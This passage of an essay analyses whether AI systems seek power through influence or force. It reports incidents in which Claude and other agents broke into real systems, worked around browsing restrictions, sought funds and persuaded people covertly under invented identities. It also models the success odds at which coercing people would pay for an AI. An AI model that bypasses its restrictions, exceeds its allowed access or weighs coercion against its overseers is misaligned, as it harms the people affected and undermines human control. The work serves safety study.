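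METR's evidence about motives has serious limits. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not have time to check the table's categories in detail, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate both the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced the behaviour.

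### Claude and the simulation that was real

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead. In September 2026 Anthropic reassessed incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to confusion, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what they wrote.

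Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting models partway through the exercise with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Confusion therefore explains much more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

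Mythos 5 also looked for money when its task was only to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It needed an account on a public software site, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find funds to pay for one. This is a clear case of seeking resources as a means, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task.

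In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was a simulation.

Two reports from October describe more such behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

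Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required payment or to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Getting past a restriction to reach one piece of data looks more like persistence with a task than a desire for control. In other cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, which may be harmful but does not usually give the sender any power.

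### When agents leave control alone

Serious incidents are a tiny share of what agents do. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, many of them from training and testing, and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had already identified. This is some evidence against a strong terminal desire for control, since an agent with that desire should seek control whenever it has the opportunity. It is weaker evidence against an instrumental motive, because in most tasks an agent has nothing to gain from breaking out.

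Google reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring, even in tests meant to elicit sabotage. How much this reveals about instrumental motives depends on what sabotage would have helped the model do. An informative test would compare the model's behavior on a task that monitoring kept it from finishing with its behavior on a task that monitoring did not affect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a similar comparison between shortcuts that helped and shortcuts that did not.

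## Whether an AI seeking power as a means would use influence or force

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that nobody had offered them. An AI system can also gain access because people give it willingly. For example, office staff might find their coffee robot so reliable that they give it a key to the kitchen, then let it order supplies, and eventually ask it to run the catering budget. The robot would then control more than it would have gained by picking the kitchen lock. A system that wants power only as a means doesn't prefer either route for its own sake, so it should take whichever serves its goal better.

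A person may seek prestige because she wants to be admired, or she may use it as a method, making herself useful and trusted so that others will do what she wants. A doctor may enjoy her patients' respect, or she may only want them to take their tablets, in which case she would be just as happy if they did so on a pharmacist's advice. The difference matters when force is an option. A person who wants admiration loses some of it by frightening people, even when frightening them works, whereas an AI that uses prestige only as a method loses just the help that their goodwill would have brought.

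The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that an agent's choice of means depends on its goal, abilities and starting position. Someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous first, pay people to follow her, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. They expect a capable AI to prepare to succeed whatever happens, as a traveller carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down. It could do this without controlling resources that people depend on. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

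### The case for influence

Influence usually takes less effort and carries less risk than force. Asking a technician for a password takes one message, while breaking in takes skill and may leave evidence. Influence also avoids the retaliation that Zador thought would deter a robot from attacking, and the coalitions that people form against bullies. Cheng adds that people put up with a coercer only while he stays strong enough to hurt them. An AI without a body may also need people to do physical work, and Levinstein and Rushing suggest that it might want them around to trade with.

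AI can supply the kind of knowledge that people defer to. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, people deferred to good hunters to learn from them. A language model can offer expertise in medicine, law and programming at once, and people may then trust it more than its skill justifies. Cheng cites evidence that followers copy prestigious people even outside their area of expertise, and that they forgive more rule-breaking from prestigious leaders than from dominant ones because they trust prestigious leaders' morals more.

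The same theory gives a reason to expect people to defer less to AI, because chatbots are not scarce the way good hunters were. One chatbot can advise millions of people at once, and several companies sell similar ones, so nobody has to win a chatbot's favor to get advice. But users who want an assistant to answer their email have to give it access to their account, and that access is a kind of power.

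### The case for force

People can take back what they gave freely. The office staff may buy a better robot, and the trust they placed in the old one will then be useless to it. Influence also works poorly when people dislike the goal. Lenin's party, for example, ran in the election for the Constituent Assembly and dissolved the assembly after losing.

Levinstein and Rushing think an AI could turn to more aggressive measures if it saw people, or another AI that people might build, as a real threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need.

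Suppose that influence would be worth 60 to an AI, successful coercion 100, and failed coercion −200. If p is the chance that coercion succeeds, coercion is the better choice when

100p − 200(1 − p) > 60, so p > 260/300, or about 87%

If an AI had a 20% chance of success, coercion would have an expected value of −140, so the AI would cooperate. If its chance later rose to 95%, the expected value would be 85 and the AI would switch to coercion, even though its goal had stayed the same.

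The threshold moves with the value of influence:

| Situation | Value of influence | Chance of success at which coercion pays |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60 | 87% |
| People are as likely as not to withdraw their trust before the AI gains anything | 30 | 77% |
| The developer is about to replace the AI | 0 | 67% |
| The law gives the AI a secure way to pursue its goal | 80 | 93% |
| Greater ability makes the AI's influence more effective | 90 | 97% |

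The last row shows why growing stronger need not push an AI towards force. The same abilities that would help it win a fight could also help it get what it wants peacefully.

Repeated dealings can raise or lower the chance of success at which coercion becomes better than influence. They discourage coercion only if the AI would still need people's cooperation after it succeeded. Suppose influence brings 60 in each of two years, while successful coercion brings 100 once and then nobody will deal with the AI again. Influence is worth 120 in total, so it is better than coercion even if coercion is certain to succeed. But suppose success brings lasting control, worth 100 a year for ten years, while influence would bring 60 a year over the same period. If failure still means a loss of 200 and no further gains, the threshold falls to 67%.

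The example also leaves out any dislike of coercion. Training might give an AI a reluctance like the one that would stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. If the act of coercing people were itself a loss of more than 40 for the AI, coercion would be worse than influence even if it were certain to succeed.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

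| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers.

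The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. When it was limited to human speed and message length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. Someone who takes an AI's advice on tax policy may never find out whether it was good, whereas a boy in a hunting camp can see who brings home meat.

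When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In one experiment, a chatbot's covert persuasion changed opinions much less than open persuasion did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Over eight weeks, it moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. This may be because the topic seldom came up, and a chatbot cannot make people stay and argue about it.

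Getting voters' attention also seems to be the obstacle in elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one American campaign targeted with chatbot messages replied. If replying led to a shift as large as the 21 points above, messaging 10,000 voters would change about 36 minds. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an election.

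Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI's overall persuasiveness somewhere between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. He discusses exceptions, including a covert experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked in the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. The people on that forum had asked for arguments, so the AI already had their attention.

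An AI that wanted more access might need to convince only the engineer who reads its reports, rather than a majority of voters. She already pays attention to it as part of her job, so her situation is closer to that of the paid volunteers in the laboratory conversations than to that of someone who receives an unwanted text message. But she may be more suspicious than the volunteers, and she can check some of what the AI tells her.

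### Whether freely given deference is safe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI coordinating a bid for power. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need people to do the work. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can afford it because somebody pays for her work too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century.

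If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human workers and close human oversight would lose to companies that did not. Wages would shrink, so people would have less influence over what the economy produces. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. In the milder version, people would remain comfortable but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy, leaving people unable to afford necessities.

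Labour's share of income has long been stable despite earlier machines, which counts somewhat against this forecast. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, while AI may outperform people at nearly all tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

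A camp could defer to a good hunter fairly safely because it could stop listening to him and still hunt. A company that has replaced its accountants with an AI cannot stop listening to it so easily. Keeping the accountants would make the company's deference safer, but it would also make the AI's influence less secure and so make force relatively more attractive to it, as in the second row of the table of thresholds. However, people who can manage without an AI are probably also better able to defeat it, which lowers its chance of succeeding by force.

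In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give superintelligent systems authority. The argument is that refusing becomes irrational once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

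Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern society but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that legitimacy should never give way to efficiency.

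Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, since a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, but it is less clear for many tasks together. Suppose a mayor lets AI draft the budget, assess planning applications and decide which complaints reach her desk. She still holds her office and approves everything, but she may have nobody left who could tell her that a recommendation was wrong. People could reach this position without wanting to. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry think AI will inevitably take over the running of institutions, whether or not they think this is good.

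OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would directly affect the choice between influence and force, because they would make an AI less likely to succeed at coercing people. They would do less to stop people from deferring to AI, since people can come to depend on a system only slightly better than they are.

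### Rights that would make trade more attractive

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose making the peaceful route more valuable to AI. They argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The numbers below are invented payoffs for the AI. People face the same choice with the same payoffs.

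| | People leave the AI alone | People try to disable the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves people alone | 2 | 0 |
| The AI attacks | 3 | 1 |

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from many small exchanges over a long period. In their view, a right not to suffer needless harm would do little by itself because it would not create these gains.

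Suppose trade adds 2 for each side as long as neither attacks. Peace is now worth 4 to the AI, more than the 3 it would get by attacking people who had left it alone. But if it expected an attack, it would still do better to attack, getting 1 instead of 0. With these numbers, it should keep the peace only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep it too. Courts that reliably enforced an AI's contracts might provide part of the common authority that Hobbes thought distrustful people needed.

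One objection is that trade protects people only while they have enough to offer. An AI that did every job better than people might still hire them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him to save her time. But if people's work were worth 5 units to the AI and the land and electricity they use were worth 50, the AI would gain far more by taking those resources than by trading, provided it could do so safely.

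Property rights could also lead to the same loss peacefully. An AI that could own things might earn more than people and outbid them for land and power stations, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Governments could limit what AI systems may own, but this would make the legal route less attractive. If a limit reduced the value of that route from 80 to 65, coercion would become the better option for the AI at an 88% chance of success instead of 93%.
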